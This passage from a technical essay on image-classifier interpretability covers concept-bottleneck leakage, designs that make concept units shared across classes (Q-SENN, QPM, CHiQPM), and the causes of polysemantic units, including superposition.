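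Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can get well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of a species rather than what is visible. The exact ceiling is uncertain because the annotations contain mistakes, and a careful observer would probably agree with the class-level labels more often than the crowdworkers did. Keeping only the annotations that workers were most certain about raises agreement to just 84%, but workers can be certain and still wrong, for example when they label a rufous belly as red. Even so, a model seems unlikely to reach 97% from visible parts alone, because many photographs don't show the tail or the legs.

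If concept units carried only their concepts, a model shouldn't identify species much better than the concepts allow. Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers on the photographs' annotations alone, and the best identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. Bottleneck models given the photographs often exceed 70%. Leakage doesn't explain all of the difference, because a network trained on thousands of inconsistent annotations can average out some of their errors, and its scores may then be more informative about the species than one worker's answers. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as a rough reference point rather than a limit.

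They next tested how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores of each of two trained models. One was a joint bottleneck like that of Koh and colleagues. The other was a concept embedding model, which represents each concept internally as a list of numbers and bases its predictions on these lists.

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from concept scores | Accuracy from scores rounded to on or off |
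|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | Same for whole species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | Separate for each photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model | Same for whole species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept embedding model | Separate for each photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With class-level labels, rounding the scores lowers accuracy by almost nothing, because the pattern of on and off units is enough to identify most species. Making the units binary therefore doesn't protect against leakage here, and the same concern applies to the binary units of Park and colleagues. With separate labels for each photograph, rounding lowers the accuracy of the joint bottleneck by 5 percentage points and that of the embedding model by 13, so more of the class information is in the exact size of the scores. The embedding model also uses class information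 that isn't in its scores. It is 15 points more accurate than a classifier given only the scores, and a classifier given the internal lists closes this gap.

Class information can also enter the scores from parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the concept. Saralajew and colleagues trained concept units with class-level labels but without a training signal for the species, and limited how much of the picture each unit could see at once. When the units could use the whole picture, a linear classifier identified the species of 72% of the birds from their scores. This fell to 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels and to 16% with patches of 9 by 9. Some loss is expected because a small patch can't show a concept such as the shape of a wing, and the units' accuracy on their own concepts also fell, from 96% to 90% and then 76%. But reducing the view from the whole picture to 33-pixel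 patches made the units only slightly worse at their concepts, while removing much of their information about the species. When the researchers added the species as a training target to the 33-pixel model, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, and concept accuracy dropped from 90% to 71%.

Limiting the patches also showed where a unit responds. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often a unit's peak fell close to the part it was named after. With class-level labels, this happened in 80% of cases for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. This is probably because class-level labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so a distinctive head predicts the wing and tail labels as well as the wing and tail do.

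This affects the number of concepts a unit responds to as well as the number of classes. A unit named after a wing pattern that 20 species share may respond instead to those species' heads, which may look nothing alike. Its class count would match the labels and its concept accuracy could be excellent, but it would be closer to a polysemantic unit than to a detector of wing patterns. Leakage through the size of the scores also affects the class count. If the score for "black wings" is much higher for a few species than for the rest, the unit will appear narrower than its label under a measure based on total activation, but a threshold of 0.5 will hide the difference.

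An earlier test of leakage removes concepts from the model. A single attribute reveals little about the species, so Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reasoned that accuracy should drop significantly when a model has fewer attributes. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Margeloiu and colleagues found that jointly trained models encode information about the class beyond the concepts.

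Saralajew and colleagues agree with the researcher Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga that a model with too few concepts may need some leakage to be accurate. The 112 bird attributes are too few, since many species differ in ways that the attributes don't cover. Leakage becomes a problem when a person relies on a concept's score to understand or correct the model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to and measured how the embedding model's scores changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on average, compared with 0.017 when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and someone who looked only at the concept scores would have had little chance of finding out why.

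## Designs that make concept units shared between classes

In a supervised bottleneck for birds, classes share units because they share the concept labels used to train those units. When a model learns its concepts without such labels, its designer has to decide whether a unit should serve one class or many. Researchers have argued for both options and built models of each kind.

### The case against one unit per class

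If a classifier labels a photograph "red fox" because a unit that detects red foxes is on, the explanation is circular, since it only restates the label. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues make this objection to PIP-Net, a 2023 interpretable classifier in which many units respond to only one class.

An explanation that names a red coat, a pointed muzzle and a bushy tail is more useful, because someone who has never seen a fox can check each item against the photograph. It doesn't explain why the muzzle unit is on, but every explanation of this kind leaves some unit unexplained, and it is better if that unit represents a property that a person can check without already knowing the class.

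The objection applies to class detectors, which are only one kind of class-specific unit. ProtoPNet, a design from 2019, compares patches of a photograph with learned examples called prototypes, each belonging to one class. A prototype for a cardinal's crest still represents a part of the bird, so it shows the user where to look. It can't show which other birds have a similar crest, because those species have their own prototypes. People may also find the comparisons hard to follow. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite two studies in which the similarities a prototype network computed differed from those people saw.

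Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), by contrast, think networks are hard to interpret largely because each channel responds to many classes and each class uses many channels. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, they therefore train each channel in the last convolutional layer to respond to one class or a few.

Their method gives each pair of class and channel a gate, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of every three epochs on CIFAR-10, they multiply each channel's activation by its gate for the correct class. For a picture of an airplane, only the channels with open airplane gates reach the output layer. The other epochs use ordinary training. Each channel must have at least one fully open gate, and a penalty keeps the others mostly closed. They don't use the gates at test time, when the correct class is unknown.

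A ResNet20 trained this way classified 91.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 91.7% with ordinary training. Liang and colleagues also measured the mutual information between each channel and the class it was most informative about. The average rose from 0.11 to 0.16, still well short of the 0.33 that a perfect detector of one class in ten would reach. But the network came to depend on its assigned channels and could no longer recognise airplanes without the airplane channels. The ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of its channels that were most active for airplanes.

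Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity made networks less accurate. Liang and colleagues saw no such drop, possibly because they applied the gates to a single layer with 64 channels, enough for about six per class.

They also tested how well a single channel's activation map covers an animal in a photograph. For cats, the overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.47 with gates and 0.38 without. This test favours class detectors, because a channel that responded only to cats' ears would cover little of the cat and score badly, even if it detected ears reliably. The two networks also had different layers frozen during training, so the gates may not account for the whole gain.

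Liang and colleagues motivate their method partly by the finding that channels mix objects, parts, textures and colours, but the gates limit only the number of classes per channel. A channel assigned to airplanes could still respond to wings in some pictures and to blue sky in others.

### Why a sparse output layer isn't enough

Short explanations are easier to follow, so many designers limit how many units each class can use. This limit alone encourages class detectors. If a class can use only one unit, that unit has to separate it from every other class. If the class can use five, a combination of shared units could do the same job. But a fox detector needs only one link to the output, while separate units for coat, muzzle and tail need three. Training that penalises links therefore favours the detector when the layer has plenty of units.

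PIP-Net fits this argument. According to Norrenbrock and colleagues, it optimises only for sparsity, and on the 200 bird species it uses 731 units, about 12 per class, so the average unit is linked to only 3.3 species. That unit gets 24% of its activation from the species that activates it most, compared with 2% in an ordinary ResNet-50. On car models the average is 37%, and some units get 99% of their activation from one class.

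A sparse layer on top of a frozen network can't create class detectors, because it can only choose among existing units. Norrenbrock and colleagues fitted such a layer to the ordinary ResNet-50 for birds, with five units per class. The layer used 809 units, and on average the best species supplied 2.2% of a unit's activation, almost the same as before. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 78.0%. With ResNet-50's V2 weights for ImageNet, where the best class supplies 7.4% of a unit's activation on average, a sparse layer needed only 1.1 units per class. Sparsity can produce class detectors if the units keep training.

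Classes must share units if the model has fewer units than classes and every class uses at least one. For example, if a model has 50 units and links each of 200 species to five of them, there are 1,000 links, so each unit is linked to 20 species on average. Each species can still have its own combination, because there are 2,118,760 ways to choose five units from 50.

ProtoPool, a later prototype network, also shares prototypes between classes. It has 202 prototypes for the bird species and assigns about ten to each species, so each prototype is shared by about ten species on average. A prototype gets 3.1% of its activation from the species that activates it most, far less than a PIP-Net unit does.

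A small number of units doesn't rule out class detectors. A unit linked to 20 species could still respond much more strongly to one of them, especially if its weight for that species were much larger than its weights for the other 19.

### Q-SENN and its equal weights

Q-SENN removes differences in weight size. Norrenbrock and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. They train an ordinary network with an added penalty that discourages the units a class relies on from responding to the same part of the picture.
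2. They select 50 of its units (out of 2,048 in a ResNet-50).
3. They fit a sparse output layer to these units, keep its largest weights, five per class on average, and round them all to the same size.
4. They fix this output layer and train the rest of the network, so that the units adapt to their assigned classes.

They select the units only once, but go through the third and fourth steps four times. The rounding rule is

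$$w^Q = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } w \ge \epsilon \\ -\alpha & \text{if } w \le -\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the smallest weight they keep and $\alpha$ is the average size of all the weights they keep. Suppose the weights are 0.9, −0.5, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.05, and three can stay. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 0.7, and the rounded weights are 0.7, −0.7, 0.7, 0 and 0. Because the cut-off is the same for the whole layer, some classes get more than five units and others fewer.

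Equal weights reduce the training pressure on a unit to become a class detector. Suppose a red-coat unit has a weight of 2 for "red fox" and 0.5 for "cardinal". A higher activation then raises the fox score more than the cardinal score, so training may push the unit to respond to anything foxlike. If both weights are 0.7, a higher activation raises both scores equally and can't separate the two classes.

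Norrenbrock and colleagues test this with their dependence measure γ, the average share of a prediction that comes from its most important unit. The table gives their results for the bird species. Its last column comes from *QPM*, for which they retrained the models on smaller images.

| Model | Accuracy | γ | Lowest possible γ | Share of a unit's activation from its best species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
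| Ordinary ResNet-50, dense output layer | 86.7% | 10.4% | 0.05% | 2.0% |
| Sparse layer on ordinary units | 77.7% | 49.2% | 20% | 2.2% |
| Supervised concept bottleneck | 82.2% | 6.1% | 0.9% | Not reported |
| SLDD-Model | 85.7% | 46.9% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Q-SENN | 85.9% | 30.0% | 20% | 4.5% |

The first two rows show that γ depends strongly on the output layer. The sparse layer uses an ordinary network's units without retraining them, yet γ rises from 10.4% to 49.2%. The supervised bottleneck has the lowest γ, at 6.1%, but its output layer is dense, so all 112 concept units can contribute to every prediction. Its low γ is therefore not evidence that its units are more widely shared than Q-SENN's.

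The fairest comparison is between Q-SENN and its 2022 predecessor, the SLDD-Model, which also has 50 units and five per class but doesn't round the weights. Q-SENN's γ is much lower, apparently because of the rounding, since a version of Q-SENN without it has a γ of 46.8%. But part of this drop is arithmetic, because making the weights more equal lowers γ even if the units stay the same. If five equally active units have weights of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the first supplies half of the score, but if each weight is 1.6, every unit supplies a fifth.

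The last column, which doesn't depend on the output weights, shows no evidence that rounding made the units more widely shared. A unit's top species supplies slightly more of its activation in Q-SENN than in the SLDD-Model. On ImageNet, the top class's share is about equal in the two models, at 1.3% and 1.4%. Both models' units are still far from class detectors. A unit equally active for 20 species and off for the rest would get 5% of its activation from each.

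Q-SENN's units for birds also show sharing more directly. About 80% of them are clearly either on or off, and each of these is on for more photographs than the largest class contains, so it must be on for at least two species. The ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no such units.

Q-SENN correctly classified 67% of Koh and colleagues' bird pictures with swapped backgrounds, against 39% for the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues suggested that sharing concepts between classes makes a model less reliant on the background. But on a cropped version of these pictures, where Q-SENN reached 77%, PIP-Net reached 70% with mostly class-specific units, while ProtoPool reached only 43% with shared prototypes. Sharing therefore can't be the main reason for the differences between these models.

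### QPM and its binary assignments

In Q-SENN, classes have different numbers of units and some weights are negative, which makes the classes hard to compare. QPM gives every class five units, all with a weight of 1, so a class's score is the sum of its units' activations.

To find these sets, Norrenbrock and colleagues solve a quadratic program, an optimisation problem whose objective can contain products of two variables. The variable $s_d$ is 1 if the model keeps unit $d$, and $w_{cd}$ is 1 if class $c$ uses it. The program maximises

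$$\sum_{c,d} a_{cd}\, w_{cd}\, s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} r_{dd'}\, s_d\, s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d b_d\, s_d$$

subject to three constraints: the model keeps 50 units, every class uses five of them, and no two classes use the same five. Here $a_{cd}$ is the correlation between the unit's activation and the class label over the training images. The second term penalises pairs of units that correlate with nearly the same classes. The third favours units that respond to a small area of the picture.

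A small example shows what the penalty does. Suppose there are four units, two of which detect fur equally well. The model has to keep three and assign two each to "red fox" and "tabby cat". The correlations are:

| | Fur A | Fur B | Red coat | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fox | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Tabby cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The first term alone would favour keeping both fur units and the red-coat unit. The fox would use "red coat" and one fur unit, the cat would use both fur units, and the total would be 1.1 + 1.0 = 2.1. Keeping only one fur unit along with "red coat" and "stripes" gives 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.0. But the two fur units have a similarity of 1, and the penalty counts the pair in both orders, so the first choice falls to 0.1. The other pairs are less similar, and the program ignores similarities below a cut-off. The second choice therefore wins. (The example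 leaves out the third term and the rescaling that Norrenbrock and colleagues apply to the first.)

The fox score then uses the fur and red coat units, and the cat score uses fur and stripes. Since all weights are 1, the fur unit adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't affect the choice between them. The model chooses fox over cat exactly when the "red coat" unit is more active than the "stripes" unit. A class detector can't provide this kind of explanation.

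Solving the program usually takes less than four hours for the birds and about eleven for ImageNet. Norrenbrock and colleagues make this possible by relaxing some constraints at first and adding them back for the classes that violate them. When they spent three days on a more exact solution for the birds, the objective improved by 0.5%, but the model was no more accurate. After solving the program, they fix the assignments and train the network for another 40 epochs so that the units adapt to them.

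In the comparison, QPM classified 85.1% of the bird images correctly, Q-SENN 84.7% and the ordinary network 86.6%. On ImageNet, QPM classified 74.2% correctly, Q-SENN 74.3% and the ordinary network 76.1%. The largest share of a QPM unit's activation from any one class was 3.0% on the birds and 0.9% on ImageNet, so QPM's units were somewhat more widely shared than Q-SENN's.

The 3.0% is lower than the assignments imply. If each unit responded only to its assigned species, about 20 on average, the top species would account for at least 5% of its activation. So roughly 40% or more of the activation must come from species that don't use the unit. Some of this may be a faint background response, since the measure counts from each unit's lowest activation, but species that don't use a unit evidently can activate it.

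### CHiQPM and the return of class detectors

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) extends the design with a constraint that makes many of the most similar pairs of classes share all but one of their units, so that more classes have a close counterpart. For example, the bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird differ only in a unit that responds to the bronzed cowbird's red eye.

This creates a new pressure for units to become class detectors. When two classes share four of their five units, only the fifth can separate them, so ordinary training concentrates on that one. In an example with three classes, its training signal was about 4,000 times as strong as that of the shared units. If the fifth unit is meant to detect the bronzed cowbird's red eye, training may reduce the error most easily by making it respond to anything typical of that species. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore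 add a term to the loss that rewards activation in all the units of the correct class and penalises it in all others.

CHiQPM classified 85.3% of the birds and 75.3% of the ImageNet photographs correctly. With the added term, 22% of the units, or about 11 of the 50, were active for the average bird photograph, down from 40% without it. Only five units belong to any one species, so at least six of the active units belong to other species.

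Shared units also let the model give a less specific answer. If the cowbird's eye is hard to see, CHiQPM can return the set of black birds that share the clearly active units. To include the right species 92.5% of the time, it needed sets of 2.9 species on average, compared with 1.7 for a standard method that does not use the units, but the species in CHiQPM's sets have more in common.

### Whether a shared unit represents one concept

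None of these constraints prevents a unit from being polysemantic. A QPM unit used for 20 species could respond to red eyes in some and to striped wings in others. *QPM* reports that the model does learn polysemantic units, but suggests that a unit may still have a single meaning among similar classes. A unit that responds to red eyes in cowbirds and to something else in very different birds rarely causes confusion, because those birds also differ from cowbirds in most of their other units.

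They checked this for one unit, the one that separates the two cowbirds. Using each photograph's annotations, they compared the unit's activation with and without a visible red eye. Among photographs of the two cowbirds, a red eye raised the activation by almost four times the unit's overall mean. The difference shrank as they included less similar species, and across all species the unit no longer detected red eyes well.

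This is good evidence that the unit is polysemantic, but weaker evidence that it has one meaning among cowbirds. Only one of the two species, the bronzed cowbird, has red eyes, so a unit that responded to any other typical feature of that species would give much the same result. Norrenbrock and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal.

Some of the model's mistakes suggest that its units detect parts of an animal rather than the whole. It can label a bronzed cowbird as a shiny cowbird when the red eye isn't visible. Similarly, a QPM for ImageNet that separates Dobermans from Rottweilers by their heads can confuse the two when the head is hidden, though a detector of the whole animal could have used the rest of the body. These are selected examples, and they don't show what the same units respond to in other classes.

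In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock and colleagues score every unit's alignment with annotated attributes. For each unit, they find the attribute that raises its activation most and divide the increase by the unit's mean activation. The average score is 1.0 for the ordinary network, 2.2 for Q-SENN and 3.0 for the supervised bottleneck.

However, the score can't distinguish an attribute detector from a class detector. Suppose 20 of 200 equally common species have red eyes. A perfect red-eye unit has a mean activation for those 20 that is ten times its overall mean, and it is off for the rest, so it scores 10 for red eyes. A unit that detects only one of the 20 species also scores 10, because its mean over the 20 is again ten times its overall mean. This may be why the score falls from 3.1 to 2.2 when Q-SENN rounds its weights, since rounding should make class detectors less useful. A high score also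 doesn't rule out a second, unrelated meaning, because the score depends only on the attribute that fits best.

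## Why hidden units respond to unrelated things

QPM learns units that seem to mean one thing for cowbirds and something else for other birds, although its design doesn't require this. Ordinary networks have such units too. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), machine learning papers have described them since at least 2016. A 2017 article made them widely known by describing a unit that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

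The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so some units have to represent several. But a unit can also mix features for reasons other than a shortage of units.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ made-up feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list into $m$ hidden numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuild it:

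$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

Column $W_i$ of the weight matrix is the direction of feature $i$, meaning the hidden activations that the feature produces when its value is 1 and all other features are 0. Multiplying the hidden activations by $W^T$, the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, gives a reading for each feature. The constants $b$ shift the readings, and ReLU sets negative ones to zero. Training lowers the error $L$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

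Suppose there are three features, "fur", "wheel" and "window", and two hidden units. The directions can then point 120 degrees apart:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $b$ be 0. If only fur is present, with a value of 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. The network has recovered the input exactly, even though it represents three features in two dimensions. If fur and wheel are both present with a value of 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the network outputs each at half its value. If all three features are present with a value of 1, they cancel out, and the output is the same as for an empty picture.

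A strong feature can mask a weak one. If fur is present at 1 and wheel at 0.4, the readings are 0.8 for fur and −0.1 for wheel, so the wheel is not detected.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle for red, green and blue. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon colour with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no readout can distinguish them. But if colours contain at most two of the three components, each colour has its own point. So when fur and wheel come back at half strength, the information is still in the hidden layer, and only the simple readout fails to recover it.

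Both hidden units in this example are polysemantic. The first unit's activation rises with fur and falls with wheels and windows, while the second's rises with wheels and falls with windows.

### When sharing dimensions pays

The triangle would be a bad solution without ReLU. For a linear version of the model, Elhage and colleagues give an approximate formula for the error:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

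The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network, this interference makes it pointless to represent more features than there are dimensions. ReLU reduces this problem by removing negative interference. All the overlaps in the triangle are negative, so a feature that is present alone causes no error. Errors arise only when features occur together, which seldom happens if the features are rare.

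Suppose each of the three features is on (1) or off (0), independently of the others, with probability $p$, and all are equally important. The network could use the triangle, with an expected error of $1.5p^2(1+p)$. It could also give one feature its own dimension and put the other two in opposite directions along the second, where they cancel if both are on, with an expected error of $2p^2$. Or it could give two features their own dimensions and drop the third, always guessing $p$ for it, with an expected error of $p(1-p)$.

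| Probability that a feature is on | Triangle | One alone, two opposite | Two alone, one dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| 33.3% | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The triangle is the best of the three options below one third, and dropping a feature is the best above it. At 5%, dropping a feature causes about twelve times as much error as the triangle. A trained network can also adjust $b$ and the lengths of the directions, so it may not switch at exactly one third.

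Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks with two hidden dimensions on five features of different importance. When every feature was always present, the two most important features each had their own dimension, and the network did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

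If all features are rare, sharing causes little error. But a feature that is much rarer than the others gets less room, since errors on it seldom matter. When Elhage and colleagues took five features arranged in a pentagon and made one about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement dropped that feature and placed the other four in two opposite pairs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

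The room that a feature gets has a measure, its capacity:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature has capacity 1 if it has a dimension to itself and ½ if it shares one with an opposite feature. Each feature in the triangle has capacity 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. Capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, and the triangle's three capacities add up to 3 × 2/3 = 2, the most its two dimensions allow.

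*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats this total as a fixed amount to be divided among features. In the model it analyses, the most important features get a full dimension and the least important get none. Features in between share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, which means that their values are usually close to the average and occasionally far from it. An on/off feature that is usually off meets this condition if it is on less than 21% of the time. This threshold differs from the one third in the table because the model and its readout are different, so neither number can be assumed to hold for a real classifier.

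*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of layer. The first represents no more features than it has dimensions, the second represents more but still drops some, and the third represents every feature. A layer with superposition in an image classifier is probably the second kind, because photographs contain far more properties than a classifier needs to identify its classes.

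### Why the mixtures look so strange

Whether features share a direction depends on how often they occur together. In the toy networks, features that often occur together tend to be at right angles, while those that never do tend to point in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two bundles of ten features each, with all the features in a bundle appearing together. They compare the bundles to fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals, and corners, windows and doors in pictures of buildings. The directions within each bundle were nearly at right angles, so almost all the overlap was between the bundles.

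A unit might combine animal faces with car bodies because few photographs show both close up, so confusing them rarely causes an error. A unit that combined fur with ears would look more sensible to a person, but confusing those two would cause problems in almost every picture of a cat.

Features that nearly always occur together can also merge. If the toy network has room for only one of two such features, it represents their sum and drops their difference. A unit for "hooves and mane" might arise this way, and whether it responds to one concept or two is partly subjective.

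Some features overlap because they are related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which can share dimensions because they rarely appear together, with the days of the week, whose arrangement may represent their order. It also gives an imaginary example in which the directions for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle, 120 degrees apart. Unrelated features can form the same triangle, so the angles alone can't show whether the features are related.

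### From two dimensions to a real layer

A layer with 2,048 units can hold many more features than dimensions with very little overlap. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap between two of them (the cosine of their angle, ignoring its sign) is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

This is 0.5 for three features in two dimensions, as in the triangle, but only 0.02 for 20,000 features in 2,048 dimensions. These are the best cases, and a trained network may do worse.

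The number of features present at once also matters. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study how many on/off features can be present while the ReLU readout still correctly identifies them. If the features are on at random, the readout is almost always correct with on the order of $m/\log n$ present. For it to be correct for every possible combination, the number must be much smaller, on the order of $\sqrt{m}$, which is about 45 for 2,048 units. These estimates leave out constant factors, so 45 isn't a limit for any particular network.

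The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 can't contain the triangle as drawn, because its activations are never negative. But it could still hold features in superposition. Suppose each of 20,000 features switches on 40 of the 2,048 units, chosen at random. Two features then share 0.8 of their 40 units on average, an overlap of 0.02. The average unit responds to about 390 features, so it couldn't identify any of them alone, but the average of the right 40 units would identify each feature fairly well.

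Training can produce a code like this, at least in a small network. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim with 100 rare features and 50 ReLU units. The network had to set negative feature values to zero, so it had to do a simple calculation and not just store the features. When trained on the usual squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, it used 5 to 7 units for each feature and each unit served 10 to 12 features. A shortage of units therefore isn't enough to produce superposition, because the training objective must also reward sharing them.

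### Rotated features

Superposition assumes that features correspond to directions in the first place. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which one can write as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $\rho_j(x)$ is how strongly property $j$ is present in the image $x$ and $w_j$ is its direction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, treat this as one hypothesis and superposition as a further one that builds on it. The first can be true without the second. A layer might represent fewer features than it has dimensions, all at right angles, and still have polysemantic units.

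The smallest example has two features and two units. If each feature had its own unit, the directions would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each unit now responds to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, since −0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, so the features don't interfere. If both are present, the activations are 0 and 1.41, and the readings are

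$$0.71 \times 0 + 0.71 \times 1.41 = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad -0.71 \times 0 + 0.71 \times 1.41 = 1$$

Both features are recovered at full strength, whereas two features in the triangle are recovered at half strength. The units look as mixed as they do in the triangle, even though the features are not in superposition.

Features are less likely to be rotated relative to the units in layers with ReLU, because ReLU acts on each unit separately, but they still can be. In the rotated example, the second feature pushes the first unit down to −0.71, which ReLU would set to 0. ReLU would leave the activations unchanged if both units had an activation of 1 when neither feature was present. The first unit would then go up to 1.71 for one feature and down to 0.29 for the other.

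This does not hold for other layers. In a transformer, each block adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and no ReLU acts on the entries of that list. Elhage and colleagues see no reason to expect individual entries to mean anything. So in vision transformers, it matters a great deal which part of the network the units come from.

### Mixtures that arise by chance

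A layer can develop polysemantic units even when it has enough units to represent each feature separately. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity. The weights are random before training, so a unit may by chance respond to two features more strongly than other units do. Training then strengthens both connections. Lecomte and colleagues show with theory and experiments that either regularisation (a penalty on weights or activations) or noise in the activations can cause this.

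*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports that they also proved that a constant fraction of features can collide in this way even when there are more units than features. A rough calculation shows why this isn't surprising. If each of 1,000 features were assigned at random to one of 2,048 units, about 39% of the features would share a unit with another feature. About 180 units would be polysemantic, while more than 1,200 would have no feature at all. Training doesn't assign features at random, and a collision between features that often occur together would cause errors that training could correct. Frogs and trucks rarely occur together, so a collision between their features would cause far fewer errors for training to correct.

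Extra units may not help much, either. In the small networks of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), wider layers had more monosemantic units, but the monosemantic share was highest with exactly one unit per feature. Units also became gradually more polysemantic as features became more frequent. Elhage and colleagues instead found that features shared units more as they became rarer, often with sudden changes. Both results can hold because the networks and tasks were different, but they show that no simple rule connects the rarity of features with polysemantic units.

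The AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues trained with dropout, a form of noise, may be an example from vision, since far fewer of its units matched a visual concept. This fits Lecomte and colleagues' account, but it would also fit a network that spreads each feature over several units so that losing any one of them matters less.

### Features that aren't directions

A layer may also represent a property in a way that no single direction captures. Suppose two units represent the angle $\theta$ of an edge as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. The first unit responds equally to edges tilted 30 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right. This would confuse someone looking for one direction per angle, even though the two units together determine the angle.

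Similarly, a network that needs the product of two properties $x$ and $y$ can compute it as

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

Even if a layer has enough dimensions to give properties $x$ and $y$ a unit each, it could instead have units for $x + y$ and $x - y$, which would both respond to both properties. Whether those units are polysemantic depends on whether one counts such combinations as properties in their own right.

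There is some evidence that the direction of an image model's activations doesn't fully determine what they represent. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* reports that multiplying all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) by a constant can change what later layers detect. If only direction mattered, this should only have made the same features stronger or weaker. Shi and colleagues list similar findings from language models, including quantities that vary along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions. These are exceptions to a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, but they don't show that most features are non-linear, and superposition requires only some features to be directions.

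### Why polysemantic units don't prove superposition

Superposition, rotation, chance and non-linear features can all produce a unit that responds to unrelated things, so finding such a unit does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues avoid this confusion by defining superposition without referring to units. Their definition requires that the features' directions overlap and that a single readout recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Rotating the layer affects neither condition.

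According to the same survey, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic units of a trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition and the linear representation hypothesis among the field's core hypotheses. Elhage and colleagues cautioned from the start that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

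I think superposition is probably part of the explanation for image classifiers. It requires only that features are rare and that representing many of them is useful, and both are true for photographs. But this only makes superposition plausible in general, and doesn't show whether it explains the responses of any particular unit.

### Room for classes and room for parts

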